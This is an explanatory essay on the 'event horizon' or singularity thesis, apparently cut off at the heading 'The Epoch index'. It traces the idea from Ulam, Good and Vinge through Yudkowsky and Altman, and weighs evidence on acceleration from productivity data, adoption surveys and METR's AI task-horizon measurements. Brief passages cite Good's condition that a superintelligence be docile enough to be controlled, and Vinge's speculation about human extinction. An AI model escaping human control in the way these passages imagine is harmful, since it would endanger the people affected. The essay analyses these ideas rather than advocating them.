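# The event horizon thesis: does rapid technological change make the future impossible to foresee?

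## What does the event horizon thesis claim, and where does it come from?

The event horizon thesis is the claim that there is a point in the near future beyond which people cannot foresee what will happen. The name comes from astronomy, where an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, a region of space where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. Someone outside can watch things fall towards the boundary but can never receive a signal from behind it. In the thesis, the boundary stands for some coming change in technology, and the people outside are everyone alive today.

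The thesis has two versions, which give different causes for the boundary. In the superintelligence version, the cause is the arrival of minds that far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. On this view, people cannot guess what comes next once such minds are making the discoveries and decisions. In the speed version, even without a new kind of mind, so many technologies change so fast at the same time that a forecast is out of date before anyone can use it.

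Much of the literature calls the same coming change "the singularity". In physics, the singularity is the centre of a black hole and the event horizon is its edge, but writers on technology rarely distinguish the two.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

Accounts of the event horizon thesis usually start with a sentence about John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on computing. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir published the year after von Neumann died, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, such as zero for 1/x, so the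 word would have come easily to either man.

Ulam's account gives the thesis little support. He does not make clear which of them used the phrase, and he mentions neither intelligent machines nor foresight. Even if life could not go on in its present form, someone might still be able to describe in advance what would replace it.

The idea of machines surpassing humans came from other sources. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The British mathematician I. J. Good then described how this could happen. In an early sketch, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for more money one that matches a baby, and soon a baby Newton. They teach it how it works and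 ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine, and science then develops explosively.

Later writers quote a passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many of them date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. But he did not treat the intelligence explosion as a limit on foresight. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends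 on building such a machine early, which is itself a forecast about what the machine would do for people.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, added the claim about foresight. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a short column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. There he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the transition would be as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. His evidence was that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story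 more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between so that the world would still make sense to the reader.

Ten years later he gave the full argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that superhuman intelligence might arise if computers or large networks woke up, if people merged closely enough with their machines, or if biologists improved the brain. He then drew an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran those simulations at far higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge called this change "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction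 writers, who had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, now felt "an opaque wall across the future" and felt that it was coming soon.

Vinge, who originated the thesis, considered superhuman intellect essential to it. He thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind, and that without superhuman intellect there would be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. By Vinge's standard, then, the version of the thesis based on speed alone does not describe an event horizon.

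Vinge did not hold strictly to his claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. He discussed what might happen there, including human extinction and minds that copy and merge parts of themselves over very fast connections. He said he had only analogies to go on, mostly from how people treat animals. But an analogy that makes some outcomes seem more likely than others is a weak forecast.

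### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI and its risks, sorted them into three schools and called Vinge's "Event Horizon". Each school has a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates Yudkowsky names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and people who expect as much change as they have lived through expect too little | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
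| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will be far weirder than most science fiction | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you must be at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can build minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

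Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology speeds up, smarter-than-human machines arrive sooner. If those machines improve themselves, technology speeds up further and the results get stranger.

The strong claims conflict when combined. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, which holds that people can't predict a world shaped by minds beyond their understanding, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, which implies that progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't say so explicitly, because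 saying that a surge will continue up to physical limits is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

This is a problem for the common argument that infers an event horizon from trend lines. The more reliable the trends are, the weaker the case that we can't foresee the future.

It also matters which of the two middle claims people mean, because a future can be far weirder than most science fiction and still be partly foreseeable. The event horizon thesis proper is the stronger claim, but even its supporters allow exceptions. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, define the thesis and add that someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict that it would probably reach them, without knowing how.

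The use of the word "singularity" for a limit on foresight seems to start with Vinge. Yudkowsky also credits him with coining the word, which isn't quite right, since in 1993 Vinge himself quoted Ulam's earlier use of it.

### The speed version

The speed version has no single author, and it appeared early as a misreading of Vinge. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people. The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", but describes only the pace of change and leaves out the smarter minds in Vinge's *Omni* column of six years earlier.

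A typical recent example is RedShark News' *Technological event horizon*, a column on a website about video technology. The columnist argues that change is now so fast, and affects so many fields, that the point beyond which nobody can predict the shape of the future, which was far off a few years ago, is moving closer. The column claims that discovery is about a million times faster than it was for early humans, who might have needed 50,000 years to invent the axe, because important new tools now arrive almost every week. The arithmetic is roughly right (50,000 years is 2.6 million weeks), but the comparison is only meaningful if one week's new tool matters as much as the axe, and the columnist gives no reason to think so.

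The column's better evidence is a small case from AI research. The columnist recalls that in December 2019 the consensus was that a hard problem with GANs, a kind of AI system that can generate images, would take a decade or more to solve. By February 2020 researchers had largely solved it. One episode can't show a trend, but this is the right sort of evidence because it compares a forecast with what happened.

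The columnist also concedes that prediction is fairly easy when the future holds more of what already exists, such as video with more pixels, even if growth is exponential (a constant percentage per period). This seriously weakens the argument, because it means that speed alone does not make the future impossible to foresee. The difficulty must come from new kinds of things or from interactions between fields, as in the column's closing example of AI combined with quantum computing.

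The image has changed as well. A black hole's event horizon is a sharp boundary in a definite place, but the columnist describes something more like visibility in fog, which can get better or worse and moves along with the traveller. Forecasters call this the prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead forecasts of a given kind stay accurate enough to use. A shrinking prediction horizon would be a serious problem for planners, but it would not be a fixed limit on what can be foreseen.

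*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) states the speed version from inside the AI industry. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He describes several technologies that push each other forward. AI helps researchers build better AI, and the money it earns pays for more data centres. Robots may come to run the supply chains that build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He expects both intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and he finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. Altman sells this technology, and Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that some readers accused Altman of shameless hype.

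Altman's essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He later calls progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If "event horizon" has Vinge's meaning, these two statements are inconsistent. A quantity that doubles every year is, at any date, about a thousand times larger than it was ten years earlier and about a thousand times smaller than it will be ten years later. The curve looks the same from every point, so no point on it can be a horizon. Altman also makes forecasts even though he says we have already passed the horizon. He expected systems that work out novel insights in 2026 and thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

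Altman probably means something else by the term. Kahn takes Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and says AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the same thing. A black hole's horizon blocks the view from outside and is also a point of no return, but Altman seems to mean only the point of no return. That would also fit his remark that things are so far less weird than they ought to be, since someone who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the horizon.

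The arguments of 2026 have the same ambiguity. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Altman said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, has made the same claim since January. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no, saying that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported another expert's view that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, does not prove Altman's case. The Sydney objection is about whether machines have begun to improve themselves, not whether people can still foresee the future, and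 either change could happen without the other.

### Three claims that can come apart

People who invoke the thesis usually treat three claims as one: technology is changing faster than ever, foresight fails as a result, and this is a break with the past. They often present evidence for one as evidence for all three.

Change could be faster than ever and still be easy to forecast. This is the central claim of the accelerating change school, and Kurzweil relies on it when he attaches dates to his predictions.

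Predictions can also fail for reasons unrelated to the pace of technological change. Ulam said that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events before the Second World War, and the military events during it, were amazingly correct. But after the war, von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps because of game theory, which would have led him to the same mistake even if technology had been changing more slowly.

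The event horizon thesis claims a break with the past, so it requires that people were once better at predicting the future than they are now. The RedShark columnist says they were, but offers no old forecasts as evidence. If people in 1900 were just as bad at predicting technology, today's failures are not unusual.

The two versions need different parts of this package. The speed version needs acceleration, because without it nothing explains why foresight should fail. The superintelligence version does not, because a mind far smarter than any human would be just as hard to predict if it arrived after a century of slow, steady work.

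### What counts as a good forecast

Testing any of this means scoring forecasts. A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that will either happen or not by a set date, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. "AI will transform society" is not a probability forecast, because it has no date and no test for whether it has happened. Good came close to making one when he put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century above 50%. The century ended without such a machine, but that alone doesn't make him a bad forecaster, because events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten.

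To judge a forecaster, you need many forecasts. You can then check calibration, meaning whether events the forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Ulam's praise of von Neumann can't establish this, because Ulam left no list of von Neumann's guesses or their probabilities. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is a common measure that rewards both calibration and boldness. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

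A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. The forecaster chooses which cases count as comparable, called the reference class, and that choice can determine the forecast. Vinge reports Charles Platt's objection that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. If the reference class is "predictions of superhuman machines within a few decades", the base rate of success in 1993 was zero. Vinge instead used trends in computer hardware, which had followed a steady curve for decades and gave good reason to expect more progress. Neither choice is clearly wrong. Platt's class has a built-in flaw, though, because when an event can happen only once, every prediction whose deadline has passed counts as a failure until the event occurs.

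Vinge replied with specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is nearly a probability forecast, but it includes no probability and no test for when a machine counts as smarter than a human. The window he gave has about four years left.

In these terms, calling the present a break with the past means that no reference class fits it, so base rates give little or no guidance. That claim is about history as much as technology, and we can check it by seeing how well each candidate class fits the present.

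## Is technology changing faster now than in earlier periods?

The speed version of the thesis assumes that technology is speeding up. Researchers have counted great inventions, tracked output per hour of work, compared the pace of progress with the number of scientists producing it, and measured how quickly people adopt new tools. These measures produce different results, and people who call the present "faster than ever" rarely say which one they mean.

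### Lists of milestones

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made the best-known argument for acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). His central claim is that the "paradigm-shift rate", roughly how often a new approach replaces an old one, doubles every decade. He wrote that earlier generations expected the future to be much like their present, which had been much like their past. He thinks people misjudge the future because exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first.

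In *Reinventing humanity*, Ray Kurzweil wrote that the achievements of the whole twentieth century were worth about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that he expected roughly 20,000 such years from the twenty-first. Both figures can be reconstructed by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting back from 2000, the 1990s are worth ten years, the 1980s five, the 1970s two and a half, and so on, for a total of about 20. Counting forward, the decades are worth 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240, for a total of roughly 20,000. The 20,000 therefore follows from the doubling assumption and is not evidence for it. In Edge's *The Singularity* he equates the twentieth century with 25 years instead of 20, which suggests that these figures are illustrations, not measurements.

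Kurzweil's claim can be checked. He expected a twentieth century's worth of progress between 2000 and 2014, and the same again by 2021. The twentieth century brought the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, television, the computer and the Moon landing. The years from 2000 to 2021 brought the smartphone, social media, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. These are major advances, but it is hard to argue that they amount to twice the progress of the twentieth century. Kurzweil has a stronger case in computing, where growth has been exponential for decades, but he is less convincing when he extends that pattern to technology as a whole.

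Writers in this tradition measure technology as a whole with lists of milestones. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes how Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, built his list in 2002. He collected important events in the history of the universe from several sources and assumed that all of them were equally important. He then scored each event's complexity as its importance divided by the time until the next event. The scores therefore depend only on the gaps between events, which depend on which events the compiler includes.

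Lists of important inventions are unreliable evidence of acceleration, because people remember recent events better than old ones. Suppose that important inventions arrived at a steady rate, but that the chance of a compiler listing one was inversely proportional to its age, so that an invention from 100 years ago was a tenth as likely to be listed as one from ten years ago. The list would include about as many inventions from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and as many again from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. It would appear to show a dramatic acceleration even though the rate of invention never changed. Some acceleration surely did happen, since writing, printing and the steam engine came thousands and then hundreds of years apart, but a list like this can't show how much of the apparent acceleration is real and how much is due to forgetting.

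According to *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of events from the origin of life to the information revolution without knowing of Kurzweil's, and it fits a very similar curve that reaches infinity around 2027. This second list makes it unlikely that Kurzweil picked his events to suit his conclusion, but it doesn't correct for a bias the two men share, since both lived through the same recent decades and know them best.

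Modis himself doubts the acceleration will last. His milestones fit a curve that rises to a singularity, but they fit about as well on the first half of a logistic curve, which climbs like an exponential, then slows and levels off. He prefers the logistic curve, partly because societies tend to rein in runaway trends, as they did with road deaths. Twenty years after his first list, he checked both curves against events and reported the results in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none had occurred. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033.

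A supporter of Kurzweil might reply that this is not a clean refutation, since the iPhone came out in 2007 and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone about as important as the internet, which means it arrived at least eight years earlier than Modis's own curve had forecast. He now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052. Grinin's *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* mentions another debate, over whether worldwide innovation is already declining. The same method can support a singularity, a plateau or a decline, depending on who compiles the milestones, so it is a poor measure of the pace of change.

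### Output per hour

Economists get around the problem of choosing milestones by looking at what inventions do for production. Labour productivity is the amount of goods and services, adjusted for inflation, that people produce in an hour of work. If technology transforms the economy, this number should rise quickly. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has used it to argue that the great period of change is behind us. Gordon (2018) gives these growth rates for the whole US economy, to which the last column adds how long productivity would take to double at each rate:

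| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 25 |
| 1970–2006 | 1.75% | 40 |
| 2006–2016 | 0.97% | 72 |

Output per hour of work quadrupled between 1920 and 1970. Over the 46 years from 1970 to 2016 it only about doubled, even though those years included the arrival of the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone.

Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) calls 1870 to 1970 the "special century". According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review, the innovations of that century went deeper and wider than those of any industrial revolution before or since, and they changed working conditions, health and what ordinary people could buy. The New York Review of Books notes that Gordon expects slower growth partly because many of these changes could happen only once. Running water, for example, ended the work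 of carrying water into the house, and later improvements to the pipes could not save that labour again.

The strongest reply is that official statistics miss what digital technology gives people. Steven Kotler, who wrote *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, argues in an interview with Katsomitros in *The future is upon us* that a smartphone gives its owner, for free, capabilities that would have cost millions a few decades ago. The gap is real, since a free map adds almost nothing to measured output. But the statistics also missed a great deal in the special century, when infant mortality fell enormously. The price of clean water didn't reflect the value of saving children from typhoid. Correcting for everything that output leaves out would raise the figures for both periods, and it isn't obvious that it would raise the recent ones more.

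The answer also depends on which period one treats as normal. In an earlier paper, *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, Gordon pointed out that the slow growth after 1972 resembled the slow growth of the late nineteenth century. Perhaps both slow periods were ordinary, and the fast growth from the First World War to the early 1970s is what needs explaining. If so, the United States has already entered and left a period of exceptional change.

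Gordon's table stops in 2016, and productivity growth has picked up since. The official quarterly figures cover only nonfarm businesses, so they aren't exactly comparable with his numbers for the whole economy, but they can be compared with earlier figures in the same series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, gives average growth of 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and 2.1% a year since 1947. The newest figures, released on 5 November, show annualised growth of 3.6% in the third quarter, 2.1% over the past year, and 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The bureau also raised its growth estimates to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

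Productivity growth has recovered to almost exactly its average rate since 1947, which is about 1.5 times its rate between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The 3.6% figure for a single quarter means little on its own, because these numbers change a lot. In the same release, the bureau raised its estimate for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

No one knows how much of the recovery comes from AI. The bureau notes that output per hour also depends on investment, how fully firms use their factories and how they organise work. The Washington think tank CSIS urges caution in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, noting that the Congressional Budget Office began including a gain from AI in its baseline forecast in February 2026. If the gain doesn't come, the government will have less revenue than it planned for.

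Gordon and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson publicly disagree about productivity growth. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Gordon doubted that growth would reach 1.8% a year across the 2020s, after averaging 1.1% in the 2010s. It has averaged 2.2% a year so far, so it would have to average less than about 1% from now until the end of 2029 for him to be right, assuming the two economists use the same official series. Gordon will probably be wrong about the 2020s, but his historical claim would survive, since 1.8% is still far below the pace of 1920–1970.

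### The effort behind each advance

Kurzweil argues that each technological advance makes the next one easier. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests something close to this. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the amount of growth each researcher produces. If each advance makes the next one easier, research productivity should hold steady or rise.

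Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity is falling sharply. Their clearest example is Moore's law. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady rate, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chip-making has halved about four times. They found the same pattern across the industries, products and firms they examined.

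A smooth exponential curve can depend on growing effort. Chip density kept growing at a steady rate because firms hired more and more people to work on it, and that growth would have slowed if they had stopped hiring.

The result depends on treating equal percentage gains as equal amounts of progress. On that definition, going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Measured instead by transistors added per researcher, research productivity would have soared. The percentage definition is the right one for a theory of economic growth, and Kurzweil also needs it, since he describes progress in doublings. The finding does not show that change has slowed, because chips improved as fast as before, although this took much more research.

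Activity is a poor measure of technological change. Kotler's "greatest proof" of exponential technology was that 71 vaccines were in the pipeline within three weeks of the announcement of Covid-19. That figure counts attempts, which can multiply while each one achieves less. A better argument for rapid change is that vaccines reached the public within a year, far sooner than for any earlier new disease.

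AI could increase research effort without adding researchers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an invention that improves how people invent, and that it will therefore lead to faster productivity growth. They call the evidence "suggestive", and the faster growth they predict has not yet happened.

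### How fast people take up new tools

The best evidence that technological change is accelerating comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to general use. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This suggests that adoption was speeding up long before AI.

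Generative AI has spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that nearly 40% of people in the first survey had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, their published paper, reports that the figure for generative AI was 45% by the end of 2024. The lead over earlier technologies was larger for overall use than for use at work. The latest estimate, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, is 62% in May 2026.

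The comparison somewhat favors AI. The Decoder, a news site about AI, pointed out that a personal computer cost a household weeks of wages in the 1980s and that the internet needed new infrastructure. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned, which makes its fast spread less surprising. Later technologies can often spread faster because they use networks built for earlier ones. But the speed still matters for how much time society has to adjust, whatever the reason for it.

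Adoption is much lower among firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of individuals, about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Firms are catching up quickly, and their adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the bureau changed its method.

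Both figures can be right because the bureau counts firms, giving each the same weight whatever its size, while the other survey counts workers. If one company has 100 employees and nine others have 10 each, and the only people using AI are 60 employees of the large company, then 10% of firms use AI but 32% of workers do. Some employees also use chatbots without telling their employer, so the survey of workers counts them while the bureau may not count their firm.

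"Use" also covers a very wide range. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, count anyone who uses generative AI for their job or outside it, so a person who asks for a birthday poem counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Nearly 90% of users said they use it every week, but only a quarter said they use it daily. At the end of 2024, 27% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week, and only 10% had used it every workday. Surveys also differ on whether use at work is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists one that found a fall, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues found a rise towards 50%.

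Many workers can adopt a technology while output barely rises. Suppose, to take invented but reasonable numbers, that 40% of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, and that it saves them a quarter of the time in those hours. The economy then saves 1% of its working time. If people put half of the saved time into more work, output rises by about half a percent. This is a one-off gain, so AI adds to growth every year only if its use or usefulness keeps rising.

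It is unclear whether people do put the saved time into more work, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates simply assume they do. Gains may also be delayed. Economists describe a "J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on a new technology, on training and on reorganising, and measured productivity falls or stalls before it rises. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who said in February that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He was echoing Robert Solow's remark about computers in the 1980s, and computers did show up in the statistics in the late 1990s. The J-curve is hard to disprove, because for several years a technology that will raise productivity later looks the same in the data as one that never will.

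### Two lives of 56 years

Comparing two Americans makes the percentages easier to picture. One was born in 1870 and turned 56 in 1926, and the other was born in 1970 and turns 56 in 2026.

| | 1870 to 1926 | 1970 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Kerosene lamps, coal stoves and water from a well; by 1926, electric light, taps and flush toilets in many city homes | Electric light, hot water, refrigerator and television from the start; later the microwave, flat screens and LED lamps |
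| Travel | Horses and steam trains; by 1926, mass-produced cars, and aeroplanes that carried the mail | Cars and jet airliners from the start; later safer and cleaner cars, many of them electric |
| Communication | Letters and the telegraph; by 1926, the telephone, cinema and radio | Landlines and broadcast television; later email, the web, smartphones and video calls |
| Medicine | Most doctors did not yet accept that germs cause disease; by 1926, clean city water, X-rays and insulin | Antibiotics and the polio vaccine from the start; later MRI scans, IVF, HIV drugs and gene editing |
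| Information | Books, newspapers and memory | Libraries and pocket calculators; later search engines and AI that writes text and code |

The person born in 1970 could go back in time to their parents' kitchen and cook dinner, but the person born in 1870 would, as a child, barely have recognised a modern city kitchen of 1926. The average manufacturing week also shortened, from a little over 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to below 50 after the First World War, according to *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017), a post on the economic history blog Merchants and Mechanics. In Gordon's figures, hours of work per person fell by 0.36% a year from 1920 to 1970 and did not change from 1970 to 2006.

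Communication and access to information changed far more during the later life. Someone born in 1970 learned to look things up in a card catalogue and can now ask a machine a question in plain English and get a competent answer. Nearly everything else changed more during the earlier life, including how people lit their houses, kept clean, travelled and stayed alive.

The table describes Americans living in cities. In 1926 most American farms had no electricity, so a farmer born in 1870 might have read about the new technologies but still used kerosene lamps. The slow spread of new technologies is also part of the reason productivity grew fastest after 1920, decades after the inventions behind that growth. Outside the United States, someone born in a Chinese village in 1970 may have gone from carrying water and riding a bicycle to taking high-speed trains and paying by phone, and so have lived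 through much of the change in both columns.

### Which sense of "faster than ever" holds

People take up new technology faster than they used to. Good survey evidence supports this, at least for generative AI in the United States, and the longer record of many countries points the same way. Planners now have less time between the first product and mass use than they did in 1926.

Technological change is not faster now as measured by output or, for Americans, by the breadth of change in daily life. Productivity is growing at its post-1947 average rate, and by Gordon's numbers it grew much faster in the half-century after 1920. Advances have not become easier to make either. In chips, where progress has been the most regular, keeping the same pace has taken many times more people.

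Every known way of counting important inventions favours the ones people remember, so claims that breakthroughs come faster than ever can't be confirmed or ruled out. Quick adoption may still lead to quick growth, but output per hour would have to grow at close to 3% a year for most of a decade to show that the economy was matching its mid-twentieth-century pace, and a few good quarters in 2026 are not enough. These measures are averages, however, so they can stay ordinary while a single field moves extremely fast.

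## How fast are AI, spatial computing, bioengineering and energy each changing?

The speed version of the thesis covers artificial intelligence, spatial computing, bioengineering and energy. If only one or two of these fields are changing rapidly, the thesis applies only to those. The measures of change have little in common (hours of work, shipments, dollars per genome), so nobody can rank the fields precisely, but the differences are large enough for a rough comparison.

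### AI: how long a task can a model finish?

AI here means mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and now write code, use software and carry out multi-step work. The best-known measure of their progress is the task time horizon, produced by METR, a nonprofit that tests such systems. A model's horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It runs the model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each human completion time. The horizon is the point where that curve crosses 50%.

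GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they finish. GPT-5's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

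METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its update of January 2026, implied something much faster, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a forum for AI forecasting, put the new rate at about ten times a year. In November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, crediting The Information, and reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The difference between the rates looks small in months but compounds quickly:

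| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 40-hour horizon after two more years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 430 hours, or 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 8 times | 2,560 hours, or well over a working year |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 4,000 hours, or two working years |

The forum post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. According to the post, the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, and companies could not keep raising the share of their computing budgets that goes to it forever. If the November figure is right, the slowdown hasn't started.

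METR has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In May 2026 it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in all, none longer than 30 hours, and estimated that the true horizon could often be half or double the published one. Fitting other reasonable curves to the same results lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and doubled some 80% horizons.

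METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times, which METR treats as exact even when only a few people attempted a task. Plausible errors moved the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long shifts the whole trend line up without changing its slope. However, he could not test one bias that could change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would be faster than measured.

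*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but did badly on work that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which a computer can give for code and mathematics but not for the choice of a research direction.

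### The Epoch index

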